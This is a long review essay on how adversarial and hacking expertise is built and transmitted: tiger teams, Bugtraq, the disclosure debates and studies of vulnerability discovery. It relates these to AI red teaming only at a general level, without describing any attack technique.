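# How adversarial expertise is built and passed on, and what AI red teaming inherits

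## What adversarial expertise is and how red teaming reached AI

Adversarial expertise is skill at finding ways a system can fail that its makers did not intend or foresee. Hackers and professional security testers are best known for it. They look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use to make a system do what it should not. Since about 2022, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have wanted the same skill and have hired or invited people to attack their models before release. They call this work AI red teaming, which means deliberately probing an AI system to bring out harmful or unintended behaviour.

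AI companies took the name "red teaming" from the security trade, along with many of its people and some of its institutions. Security people train and compete in capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), solving security puzzles to recover hidden strings called flags. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities. AI testers' best-known finds are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

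Skill of this kind involves finding the causes of flaws as well as remembering past ones. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, describes a test of OS VS2, an operating system for IBM mainframes, in which the testers found a simple coding error. They asked why it was there and traced it to a library macro, a ready-made fragment of code that programmers insert by name. They could then look wherever the macro was used, and the same flaw turned up repeatedly.

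An ordinary software tester checks whether a product meets its specification. Weissman points out that nobody writes a specification for flaws, so a penetration tester (someone who tries to break into a system with its owner's consent) has to start by guessing that the system can do some particular thing it should not. The team then checks the guess on paper or on the machine. Weissman gives ten starting points for such guesses. The first is past flaws in similar systems, so memory matters. Others depend more on where the tester looks, for example at the interfaces between parts of a system, which often no one is responsible for designing.

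A purer case comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. According to its news release *Keep telling yourself*, a Sandia red team used only attacks that were already public and announced them in advance. It still broke in, although its customers had the same list of attacks. David Duggan of Sandia described the work as finding ways to use systems "other than the way they were intended". This is the laboratory's own account, and some customers may simply have been slow to fix known weaknesses.

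### From war games to language models

Red teaming means testing a plan or system by having a group act as its adversary. The colour may go back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Its blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and its red ones for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). Red also suited the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces the military's formal use of the term to as far back as the 1960s.

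Computer security took up the practice at about the same time, using "tiger teams", a term aerospace engineers already used. A 1964 paper on programme management defined a tiger team as a group of "undomesticated and uninhibited technical specialists" who track down every possible source of failure in a spacecraft subsystem. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, US intelligence organisations had tiger teams try to break into several of the best computer systems of the day, and the teams always succeeded, according to Slayton's *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021). Majumdar and colleagues date the tiger teams to the 1990s, but Slayton bases the earlier date on a 1972 Air Force study and an oral history with an officer who worked on secure systems.

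The teams' perfect record showed that the systems were weak, but not how good the teams were, since a mediocre team might have broken in too. The record did impress people, however. Slayton treats expertise as a relationship between those who claim a skill and those who lack it, so experts have to persuade others as well as know their subject. Weissman mentions penetration tests that served as "shock therapy" for sceptical managers. By the mid-1980s the Defense Department required a penetration test for the upper grades of its rating scheme for secure systems. Slayton found that people in the military gained prestige more readily by attacking networks or fighting off intruders than by patching software and training users. Outside government, hackers in the 1990s were developing the same skill in their own ways.

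After the attacks of September 11, 2001, "red team" also took on a broader meaning. The US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, which involved no break-ins. Majumdar and colleagues argue that this was always the purpose of red teaming, and they fault AI companies for attacking finished models when they could have questioned the design from the start. Their reading of the history is selective, because the tiger teams also attacked finished machines, and Weissman places penetration testing late in development, once there is something to break into. AI companies borrowed from the computer security branch of the tradition, which was closest to their own work.

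*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might abuse AI, proposed red-team exercises for AI and asked what the history of such exercises could teach. Large-scale practice began about four years later, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes who took part. In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it brought in more than 50 experts, most of them from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on internet companies' services. That summer over 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, one of the largest hacker conferences, tried to get leading models to produce harmful content. The organisers had made the exercise easy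 enough for children who could not program. In October President Biden issued an executive order, no longer in force, that required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results with the government.

The target of red teaming shifted as the practice reached AI. A security tester checks whether an outsider can take control of a system or get at its data. Red teamers of language models do that too, but Gillespie and colleagues observe that the term increasingly covers provoking a model into hateful, pornographic or false answers, which an ordinary user might do by accident. Five of the practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) stressed the search for harmful content when they compared their work with conventional red teaming, and one participant likened it to the job of content moderators. Searching for harmful content is a different trade from penetration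 testing and has different criteria for success.

### Skill that is hard to write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully state, and usually acquires by practicing alongside others. Codification is the attempt to turn skill into written procedures, checklists, taxonomies or courses that others can follow.

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) shows how far written accounts can fall short. Collins followed seven British laboratories that in 1971 had built, or were building, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already made the simpler version could make another in a few days. Articles describing it had been published, but nobody Collins spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, though several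 had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it or taken on someone who had worked there, and a single visit was often not enough.

In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains one detail the articles left out, which is that the capacitor had to be close to the laser's top electrode. A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its resistance to a change in current) was too high for the laser to fire. Anyone who had seen a working model would have copied the metal frame that held the capacitor in the right place.

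The people with working lasers did not always know which details mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. Another laboratory spent months trying to machine them that exactly and found it impossible. An American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail for its electrodes, and its laser worked.

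None of this shows that the skill was impossible to put into words. Collins allowed that someone might yet build the laser from published sources. Some of the early articles served mainly to claim priority, and rival laboratories were guarded with visitors; one scientist admitted to telling the truth "but not the whole truth". So some of the knowledge didn't spread because people withheld it, and some because nobody had noticed it. The trouble with the wire, once noticed, can be explained in a sentence. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) later proposed a finer classification of tacit knowledge and suggested that a small addition to experimental reports could help others repeat the work. The difference between what people cannot say and what they have not said is important when studying hackers, who have their own reasons to keep secrets.

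Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's *Situated Learning* (1991) describes how newcomers pick up such knowledge. Its apprentices, among them tailors in Liberia, begin with small jobs that the shop needs, such as sewing on buttons, and move to harder ones as they become members of the trade. A mistake on a button does little harm, and the apprentice sees whole garments from the first day.

Security teachers arrived at something similar from practice. Weissman recommended mixing junior testers with seasoned ones. Irvine and Levin, in *Teaching Security Engineering Principles*, describe a course at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which teams of students took apart a flawed system, and they compare the learner to a jazz musician who absorbs theory by playing. They taught this way because security engineers, they wrote in 2001, lacked the dependable procedures that bridge builders have for applying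 their principles to a new problem. On that view, a young field relies on apprenticeship until it has better textbooks, and the need for it might pass.

### When to trust a hunch

A tester who cannot explain why a piece of code looks suspicious may still be right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when such intuition should be trusted. Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who judge well under pressure, but they found that they mostly agreed. They treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something the expert has stored in memory. Reliable intuition needs a regular environment, where cues bear a stable relation to what happens next, and long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide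 to whether an intuition is correct.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met the conditions. They could identify infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Researchers then used the results to build a training programme for new nurses. An early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid did not meet the conditions. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands, and so gave his patients the disease he had predicted. Kahneman and Klein call environments like this, where feedback misleads, "wicked", a term they take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth.

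Software does well by these standards. An exploit, meaning a working attack on a vulnerability, usually opens the system or fails to, and the tester soon knows which. Weissman describes a team that had a week to break into an agency's computer and controlled its operating system within an hour. Along the way, an error of a few bytes in their own code set off a runaway print job, so they noticed the mistake at once and corrected it. Weissman also wants the vendor to leave the copy under test unchanged while the team works. The feedback is still seriously limited, because testers learn nothing about flaws they never think to try.

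The conditions look worse with language models. Whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement, and Gillespie and colleagues point out that red teaming began while developers were still unsure which harms to look for. In the Anthropic project, the crowdworkers both probed the model and assessed its answers for harm. When testers do both, their own ratings can reinforce a mistaken idea of what counts as harmful, much as happened with the physician's hunches. Models also change between versions, so a cue learned on one may be useless on the next. Kahneman and Klein cite James Shanteau's review of the professions, in which he found that experts perform better when what they judge stays the same.

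It seems plausible that experience builds more trustworthy intuition about software than about the behaviour of language models, but this is a hypothesis, and the contrast is not clean. Programmers change software too, and when a model writes out what it refused a minute earlier, the success is as clear as any break-in. AI red teamers may be more likely to develop what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, real skill at some of a profession's tasks and little at others. A red teamer could be very good at getting past a refusal and no better than a layperson at judging how much the answer matters. If that is right, trained raters should often disagree about which answers are harmful, and veterans should lose much of their lead over novices when a new version of a model arrives, so a lasting lead would be evidence against the hypothesis.

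### Four open questions

Solitary practice may go further in hacking than in most fields, although Collins, and Lave and Wenger, suggest that people learn such skills by working with others on real tasks. A hacker alone with a computer can try a hundred things in an evening and see the result of each, whereas a laser builder in 1971 could fail for months without learning why.

People have tried to write expertise down. The nurses' cues went into a course, and RAND published a method, with a spreadsheet, meant to help evaluators of information systems think beyond known vulnerabilities. Such an aid succeeds only if its users find flaws that nobody had listed, which is harder to show than that they filled in the spreadsheet.

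In automated red teaming, software, usually another model, writes and refines the probes. Software does not tire, whereas Weissman's testers became less effective after about six months. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of algorithms' advantage over human judges to consistency, but they were discussing prediction formulas, such as those that score loan applications. They also required a reliable measure of success and little chance that changing circumstances would make the algorithm obsolete. Language models look difficult for human testers on these same points.

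A background in security may shape what AI testers notice and miss. Someone who has spent years looking for ways to break into systems may pass over a harm that needs no attacker, such as bad advice to a user who asked in good faith. A former content moderator might catch that but overlook a way to reach the data behind the model. OpenAI used people from both fields to test GPT-4. Each group can catch some of what the other misses, but there may be harms that neither would think to look for.

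## Histories and ethnographies of hacker communities

Employers did not always count a background in hacking as a qualification. In the early 1990s, prominent computer scientists compared hiring a hacker to hiring a burglar as a bank guard, according to Matt Goerzen's essay in *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* (Slayton, Muller and colleagues, 2024). By the end of the decade, companies were recruiting from the hacker underground, and some of its members were advising the military. *Wearing Many Hats* (Goerzen and Coleman, 2022) attributes the change to the practice hackers developed of publishing the vulnerabilities they found, and to their efforts to remake their public image with stunts, help from journalists and new names for themselves. It draws on dozens of interviews and archives of what hackers wrote at the time.

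### Learning in public

In the 1980s hackers met on bulletin board systems, computers that users dialled into by telephone to read and leave messages. They swapped tips on getting into different kinds of machine, and some joined secret groups that competed to control more machines. System administrators read the same boards to learn how to keep hackers out. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security*, an essay in the magazine Logic, some hackers began in the mid-1990s, after a wave of arrests, to use mailing lists and underground magazines such as Phrack to publish what they had previously shared only in small circles.

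The best known of the lists was Bugtraq, which Scott Chasin founded in November 1993. Until then, administrators had relied on bodies such as the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which turned vulnerability reports into advisories that were often vague. Anyone could post to Bugtraq directly. In the first archived message, the hacker Peter Shipley discussed a recent CERT advisory, and a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked him for "exactly the information I wanted to see without a bunch of legal noise". Goerzen and Coleman call the list a "trading zone" in *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridgement of their report. Academics, administrators, hackers and software companies' staff read one another's posts, which came from NASA and from private domains with names like Crimelab.

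When a Bugtraq post included an exploit, any reader with the right software could run it to see whether it worked, whereas readers of the articles about Collins's laser could not tell what the writers had left out. This let people earn a reputation without a degree or an employer. But the code did not record how its author had come to suspect the flaw, or how many other ideas had failed first.

Readers still had to trust the people who posted. Chasin began vetting messages in June 1995 because of what he called "the ridiculous amount of noise". The moderators later also kept out stolen credit card numbers and the occasional exploit that contained a Trojan horse, hidden code that attacks whoever runs the program.

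### The dispute over full disclosure

Bugtraq became a centre of full disclosure, which meant publishing all the details of a vulnerability. Supporters said that attackers often knew the methods already, and that publication let administrators check their own systems. They also wanted to make software vendors fix flaws faster. Hackers who reported flaws privately had found that vendors dismissed them as "theoretical" and told customers that the hackers were the only danger.

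Opponents replied that publication armed attackers and that the pressure on vendors amounted to extortion. *Network Police Blotter*, a column in the magazine of the computing association USENIX, called full disclosure one of the field's "cherished ideologies" under the heading "The Slaughter of the Innocents". The critics worried most about "script kiddies", people with little skill who downloaded exploits and used them to deface websites. Martin (2000) observed that the critics had made this case for months without evidence, though he thought evidence existed in the break-in records collected by the website Attrition and in Bugtraq's archives. Such records can show that attacks followed a publication, but not how many holes vendors would have left open if nobody had embarrassed them.

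The complaint about script kiddies is also evidence about whether adversarial skill can be written down. An exploit lets people use the product of someone else's skill without having that skill. According to the critics, people who downloaded exploits could break into systems but remained unskilled. Readers who took the code apart may well have learned more from the same mailing list posts, but the archives don't record what readers learned.

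### The campaign against Microsoft

Much of the pressure fell on Microsoft. Early complaints about the company on Bugtraq were technical, with some grumbling mixed in; a 1995 post called the encryption in Windows 95 "a Bad Joke". By 1997, Bugtraq users were discussing Windows NT, Microsoft's system for businesses, so much that a consultant started a separate list for it.

In March of that year the free software developer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was marketing as a more secure alternative to Unix. Microsoft denied any flaw and said the tool only showed why customers should protect their administrator accounts. Microsoft was partly right, since the tool worked only for someone who already had administrator access, but most security specialists thought Allison had exposed a real weakness.

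That summer, Microsoft staff quietly met three hackers who had criticized the company over dinner in Las Vegas, between the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences. One of them, Yobie Benjamin, thought the dinner was a good first effort. Another, Peiter "Mudge" Zatko of the Boston group L0pht, said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes. Within weeks, L0pht had sent mailing lists a long written attack on Windows NT and a new version of its password tool, L0phtCrack. Chris Wysopal, also of L0pht, later told SecurityWeek that L0phtCrack would never have lasted 15 years if Microsoft had fixed the problem within a few months.

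L0pht's slogan was "making the theoretical practical". Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, preferred "Global domination through media saturation", and its best-known program, Back Orifice, let people with little technical knowledge control Windows machines remotely. Slayton's view that experts have to persuade others as well as know their subject fits these groups closely. Their audience included journalists and customers who could not read code, and who found a tool that visibly worked easier to judge than a technical argument. Hackers could win standing quickly with flaws that made a good demonstration, but subtle design weaknesses and harms that built up slowly were much harder to demonstrate.

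In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority. The company hired Window Snyder, who came from the Boston hacker scene, and she started the BlueHat conference, which brought hackers in. A member of L0pht summed up the new policy as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers' campaign much of the credit for the change, but they rely on the hackers themselves for the claim that Microsoft had been stonewalling. There were also other growing pressures, as businesses were moving onto the web and the US government had begun to fear attacks on the networks that ran essential services.

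### Hats and consultancies

Hackers who wanted work also had to distinguish themselves from criminals. They did so by sorting hackers into white, grey and black hats, a convention that Bambauer and Day, in *The Hacker's Aegis*, trace to film Westerns. Black hats look for bugs out of malice or for money, and grey hats behave well or badly depending on the circumstances. Goerzen and Coleman read the colours as a scale of willingness to work inside or outside the law. White hats, at the lawful end, worked with vendors and the security establishment to get flaws fixed. The labels did not indicate skill, and some black hats were excellent testers.

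Some hackers dropped their pseudonyms at about the same time. One told Goerzen and Coleman that he wanted to take credit for his work under his own name because he knew early on that he wanted to be in the industry. In 2000 L0pht became part of @stake, a new security consultancy that advertised the hackers on its payroll. Other hackers joined companies' in-house teams, led penetration tests or investigated break-ins, and after the attacks of September 2001 several advised the US government. Hackers and vendors also worked out coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps a vulnerability quiet until the vendor has fixed it or has failed to take it seriously.

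Critics thought hiring hackers created a bad incentive. In 1999 the security researcher Marcus Ranum complained that the industry was repackaging former "bad guys" as "good guys" and selling them at $400 an hour. He advised readers who saw a frightening new vulnerability in the news to ask whether the people announcing it also sold a remedy for it.

Some of the underground agreed with him for their own reasons. In 2001 an Icelandic group put up a website for what it called the Anti-Security Movement, with a manifesto demanding an end to public disclosure. Goerzen's essay describes supporters who agreed on little else. Some believed that secrecy would make the internet safer. Others objected that hackers were giving away valuable work for nothing, and observers suspected that many just wanted to keep using the flaws they had found. The following year hackers launched Project Mayhem to shame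 white hats by breaking into their systems and publishing what they found there. One text from this circle defined a white hat as anyone who helped the security industry, even by posting bugs.

Anti-security hackers said that people disclosed vulnerabilities partly to build a résumé. If so, public archives hold more work by hackers who wanted careers than by equally skilled hackers who kept their findings private.

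### Craft and self-teaching

Ethnographers, who study a group by spending time among its members, have paid more attention to what hacking is like as an activity. In *Craft(y)ness*, Steinmetz (2015) combined fieldwork among hackers with an analysis of texts and concluded that hacking resembles craftwork. The eight parallels include an emphasis on skill, a feeling of ownership over one's tools, deep commitment and a guild-like social structure through which members learn. Hackers also tended to care more about the process than the result. Many hackers would like the comparison to craft, since 95% of those surveyed by Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, called hacking an art form (*Inside the Mind of a Hacker*, 2026).

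Steinmetz's conclusion depends partly on how he defines a hacker. He told Kansas State University, his employer, that people who break into networks only for the outcome may not completely count as hackers. Once people who do not enjoy the work for its own sake are excluded, the rest will inevitably look like devoted craftsmen. The study is better evidence about how hackers who value skill learn and judge one another than about everyone who can break into a computer.

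The guild also fits poorly with another ideal, that of the self-taught hacker. Just Tech's *Hacking Computing Expertise and Difference*, a review that draws on Coleman's earlier work, describes computer enthusiasts who shunned formal education and played with the machine until they got it to work. On this view, a hacker tries one solution after another until something is good enough. The two ideals are partly compatible, because a person can practise alone and still depend on others to suggest what to try next and to recognise good work. When Sherry Turkle studied hackers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, she found an insular group that accepted newcomers only after they had proved themselves.

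### Who gets taught

The self-taught ideal can also discourage teaching. In *Vulnerability Discovery for All* (2023), Fulton, Katcher and colleagues interviewed 16 people from marginalised groups, most of them women, who worked in vulnerability discovery in North America and Europe. They asked each person to describe their career stage by stage, including who and what had helped. One woman said her co-workers did not want to spend time teaching her. Many of the men in those jobs had learned on their own and assumed she should already know.

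Six of the 16 participants had trouble getting information out of others in the field, even though hackers publish tools, detailed bug reports and practice puzzles for free. This material is hard to use without someone to say which parts matter. One participant came to a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest knowing the phrase only as the name of a children's game. The instructions began by telling players to "SSH" into a machine, without explaining that SSH is a way to log in to a remote computer. Another participant repeatedly wrecked her small laptop by installing things she had found online.

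Almost all the participants became more confident and more active when they met their first good mentor. Most found mentors through a job, but jobs were hard to get without experience, and one participant saw entry-level advertisements that required eight years of it. A mentor assigned by an employer could also be useless, as when one participant's new firm promised mentorship but supplied a man who seemed to feel threatened by the newcomer.

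Half the participants described sexism against themselves or someone close to them, and smaller numbers described racism or sexual assault. Three chose online names that hid their identities. Because hackers commonly use pseudonyms, these participants could join the community anonymously, which few other technical fields allow, although anonymous newcomers have a harder time finding someone to vouch for them.

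Fulton and colleagues had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that most beginners face some of the same obstacles. Some of these researchers later compared groups in *A Survey of Cybersecurity Professionals' Perceptions and Experiences of Safety and Belonging* (Katcher, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The survey covered 342 people from across the security field and measured psychological safety, meaning how far people feel able to ask questions and admit mistakes. The average score was 65.5, in the bottom quarter of a benchmark covering many industries. Men averaged 66.6 and women 64.6, a difference small enough to be chance, and scores were also similar across ethnic groups. Women reported more severe harassment, but the gap was modest and the overall average was low, at about 3 points out of 12.

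The survey does not contradict the interviews, because Fulton and colleagues selected people from marginalised groups in one specialism and asked about their whole careers. Both studies missed people who had tried to enter the field and given up, so they probably understate the difficulty. Together they suggest that nearly everyone shares this problem, and that exclusion adds to it for some more than others. People learn much of this skill by asking others, but many in the community are uncomfortable doing so.

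Fulton and colleagues argue that a field with so few kinds of people in it will have blind spots. In an earlier Bugcrowd survey of 3,493 hackers, 94% were men. The argument is reasonable, but neither study tested it by comparing what different people find. Katcher and colleagues cite the closest evidence, which is a set of interviews with 21 security professionals. Some interviewees thought that belonging to a minority might make a person better at spotting anomalies, because of long practice in watching for threats to their own safety, but this was a belief about themselves that nobody had measured.

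### How "security" came to mean technical flaws

Meanwhile, threats to personal safety had become a sensitive subject for the profession. In August 2019 Alex Stamos, former chief security officer at Yahoo and then Facebook, gave the keynote at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference. It was titled *Tackling the Trust and Safety Crisis*. According to Goerzen and Coleman, he showed a triangle whose small tip represented information security, the audience's life's work, and whose broad base represented "abuse", which he defined as "the technically correct use of the products we build, to cause harm". He included harassment by former partners, trolling, child sexual abuse material and political disinformation, and said abuse accounted for the vast majority of the human harm done through technology.

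The triangle was a simple drawing, and its proportions would be hard to check because a stolen password and a year of harassment have no common unit of measurement. But the distinction is clear. In March 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 51 people and broadcast the first 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. He used the service as an ordinary customer would, taking some care to avoid notice, and did not need to break into anything. A penetration tester looking for unauthorised access to Facebook's systems would therefore have found none.

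Goerzen and Coleman argue that the history of the 1990s helps explain why security experts were unprepared for this. Hackers gained their standing by exposing flaws in vendors' products. After the vendors hired them, they kept finding such flaws but became much less willing to confront the companies. A social media company may make harassment worse by promoting whatever keeps people on the site, and Goerzen and Coleman suggest that in such cases the underlying vulnerability may be the business model. The company's security staff, however, are generally not paid to look for that kind of problem.

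Outsiders have demonstrated abuse as well as technical flaws, so the difficulty of demonstrating abuse does not fully explain why it was left out. In 2016 ProPublica journalists showed how advertisers on Facebook could keep certain groups of people from seeing housing advertisements. In 2019 Elizabeth Warren's presidential campaign ran a deliberately false advertisement on Facebook to embarrass the company for not checking political ads. Both demonstrations were much like L0pht's. The difference may lie in what each company had to do to fix the problem. Microsoft could repair its password system and go on selling Windows, whereas Facebook would have had to change the way it sold advertising.

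Some hackers never accepted the narrow meaning. Citizen Lab, founded at the University of Toronto in 2001, used penetration testing and threat models (statements of who might cause harm, by what means and to whom) to protect activists and others in civil society. Coleman's *From Internet Farming to Weapons of the Geek* describes hacker collectives in Europe and the Americas that give left-wing campaigners technical help with privacy. In 2015 an intruder published the internal files of Hacking Team, a company that sold spyware to repressive governments.

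*Wearing Many Hats* says that other communities took up the problems of harassment, surveillance and the targeting of activists only later. Adam Shostack, who was present for much of the period, thinks the report dates this concern too late. In a blog post also titled *Wearing Many Hats*, on Shostack + Friends, he points to the cypherpunks, many of them hackers, who were active in the mid-1990s and promoted encryption as a defence against government surveillance. They fought export controls on cryptography, and the period also produced privacy software such as Mixmaster and Freedom. Shostack calls the problem "a bit of a nit" in a history he otherwise admires.

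His correction about surveillance is right and makes the argument more precise. Hackers in the 1990s did take up a political harm when the adversary was a government and the remedy was software. But his examples do not include one user harassing another. A program that hides a dissident's identity can also hide a stalker's, so the cypherpunks' tools would not have solved harassment and might have made it worse.

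The gap may also have a more innocent explanation. Nothing on the scale of Facebook existed in the 1990s, and fields normally divide their labour as they grow. Trust and safety has since become a field with its own textbook, *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, which Stamos wrote with Stanford students. Security research has moved slowly. In *Where are Marginalized Communities in Cybersecurity Research?*, Chattopadhyay, Carvajal and colleagues reviewed 2,170 security and privacy papers published over two years and found 27 that dealt with marginalisation in any form. Their abstract gives the share as 0.2%, but 27 of 2,170 is about 1.2%. The count would miss papers about harassment that do not discuss marginalised groups.

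### Gaps in the record

Historians of hacking depend on people who wanted an audience. Coleman's summary for a talk on the report, the Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle* (2021), refers to "a select group of hackers" who courted journalists and released sensational tools. L0pht and the Cult of the Dead Cow left press coverage, slogans and members who still give interviews. System administrators who quietly became good at finding flaws left fewer records. Bugtraq's messages survive because somebody archived them, but much of what hackers said by telephone or on private boards is probably lost. The people who recount it to interviewers have often benefited from the story they tell.

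More case studies would not necessarily correct the picture. *Repurposing the hacker* criticises studying one hacker project at a time, because each new case revives the hope that inventive outsiders can take on a more powerful opponent. Studying hacking over a longer period also shows how companies use hackers' methods for their own purposes.

A history also cannot establish that old habits in security caused AI testers to miss something decades later. AI companies may neglect a harm because it is hard to measure, expensive to fix, or something nobody asked about, and any of these could happen on a team without hackers. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same model and instructions to testers with and without a security background and comparing their reports.

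## Studies of how people find software flaws and learn to

Daniel Votipka and colleagues made a roughly similar comparison for ordinary software, though they relied on interviews. In April and May 2017 they spoke to 15 hackers, who look for vulnerabilities in software already in use, and 10 software testers, who look for all kinds of faults before a product is released. They published the results in 2018 as *Hackers vs. Testers*, and Votipka presented them again in his 2020 dissertation, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*.

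Experts do some of their work without thinking about it, so they leave it out when they describe the job. To bring out those parts, the interviewers asked each person to break the work into goals and then into smaller steps. For each step, they asked which tools and skills it took and how the person had learned it. Votipka acknowledges that people may still have forgotten things or made themselves sound more skilled than they are.

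### The process hackers and testers share

Votipka was surprised that the two groups described much the same process. Both begin by gathering information about a program, such as which bugs people have already reported and how old each part of the code is. Three of the hackers use this step to decide whether to examine the program further.

Next they try to understand how the program works. Seven of the ten testers learned this partly by talking to the developers. The hackers couldn't do that, so they had to infer the developers' intentions from reading the code and running the program. One hacker starts by imagining what the managers asked for, writes his own version of the program, and looks for places where its machine code matches the original's.

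They then identify the attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider can influence the program. A form on a website is an obvious example. Data the program fetches from a user's social media page is easier to overlook, and only the more experienced participants mentioned such indirect inputs.

After that they explore, trying a range of inputs and reading code to see whether the program mishandles any of them. People used nearly all their tools at this step, and 17 of the 25 people preferred tools that automated simple, repetitive tasks and left them the harder problems. Seven hackers deliberately worked by hand because they thought it gave them an advantage over competitors. One reasoned that large companies would already have run the automated tools.

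Hackers and testers move back and forth between understanding the system, mapping its attack surface and exploring it until they recognise a vulnerability. A crash may reveal one, but 20 of the 25 hackers and testers described relying on intuition and knowledge of the system to see that a developer's assumption had failed, or that a simple crash indicated a more serious problem. They then write a report, and nearly all of them stressed the need to convince developers that the flaw matters.

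Weissman had published a similar procedure in 1995, so the outline of the work has been available in writing for decades. Hackers and testers both follow this outline, so it cannot explain any advantage hackers have over testers in finding vulnerabilities.

### Breadth of experience

The most important difference Votipka found between testers and hackers was the range of vulnerabilities they had come across. Both groups had similar knowledge of underlying systems, such as operating systems and networks. But most testers worked on one employer's products, whereas the hackers moved between clients and programs. Thirteen of the 15 hackers had taken part in a wide variety of hacking exercises. Only four testers had done any, and those were narrow ones at work. All the hackers read reports of vulnerabilities in many companies' software, but only one tester did.

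Participants in both groups said that experience helped at almost every step. Twenty keep a list, on paper or in their heads, of vulnerabilities they have seen, and check new software against it. One tester found by chance a flaw in a program's LinkedIn login, then checked the Facebook and Twitter logins too. A hacker spent a summer on a complex program and found nothing. He then read bug reports for similar programs, went back to the first one, and found a vulnerability after about a month. Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition would predict this.

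However, the study did not measure how well anyone performed. Hackers rated their own skill at 3.5 out of 5 on average and testers at 2.5, but three testers and only two hackers reported finding more than 500 vulnerabilities. Votipka points out that these totals depend on what people specialise in, because those who work on websites find more flaws, usually simpler ones. Self-ratings are also a poor guide, since one tester who had found more than 100 vulnerabilities rated her skill at zero. The researchers also recruited hackers by approaching top-ranked CTF teams, whose members are likely to think well of exercises. Practitioners in both groups believe, with good reasons, that breadth is valuable, but the study did not measure its effect.

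Watching people work avoids some of the problems of asking them how they work. Votipka and colleagues later observed 16 reverse engineers, who work out what a program does, usually without its source code. The researchers started from Klein's theory of how experts make decisions. In the resulting model, reverse engineers get an overview of the program, scan the parts that look promising and then run focused experiments. In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) remark that people often call reverse engineering "an art" because they understand its skills poorly. Observing 16 people is enough to begin describing those skills, but not to show which approach works best.

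Experience also leads people to overlook some flaws. Sixteen of the 25 people Votipka interviewed concentrated on one type of software, and they tended not to look beyond it. A specialist in mobile apps would examine the app but ignore the web server it depended on. Knowing a program too well can have a similar effect. One tester tried to learn "as much about it without knowing too much about it", because details are hard to ignore once you know them.

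If experience works the same way with language models, any blind spots that testers bring from security would come from what they had seen before, and teaching everyone the same procedure would not remove them. Votipka's interviews cannot test this.

These findings imply that learners need to see many flaws in many kinds of software. The participants thought that books, courses and certificates could at best prepare someone for hands-on practice. Votipka recommends that companies hire one or two hackers to work alongside their testers. One tester said something similar had worked at her company. Two colleagues with a strong interest in security began pointing out problems to the others, and within three years the whole company was paying attention to security. She said outside reviewers now found far fewer vulnerabilities in its product.

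Votipka also suggests turning old bug reports into exercises, which one of the hackers already did for himself. He took a version of a program from before a fix and asked himself "Can I see the bug?" If he couldn't, he read the report to find it. This gives the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential. A company could do the same with its own past flaws, although its testers would see only the kinds of mistake its own developers make.

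### Where beginners get stuck

The hackers in those interviews had already learned to find vulnerabilities, but Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) studied beginners in *I'm trying to learn…and I'm shooting myself in the foot*. Between April 2023 and April 2024, they watched 37 people make 51 attempts to find a flaw in a small program and use it to reveal a flag. All the participants could read C code, and most had never solved a challenge of this type.

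The researchers wrote four programs, each containing a different common flaw, and switched off the usual protections. Each beginner had an hour to work on one program, with its source code, a sheet listing every command needed for the solution, and access to the web. Every ten minutes the interviewer gave a hint. The hints covered, in order, the name of the flaw, its location, a general strategy, the first steps of the solution, and individual help. The researchers coded 3,950 events in the recordings, such as searches, mistakes and signs of frustration.

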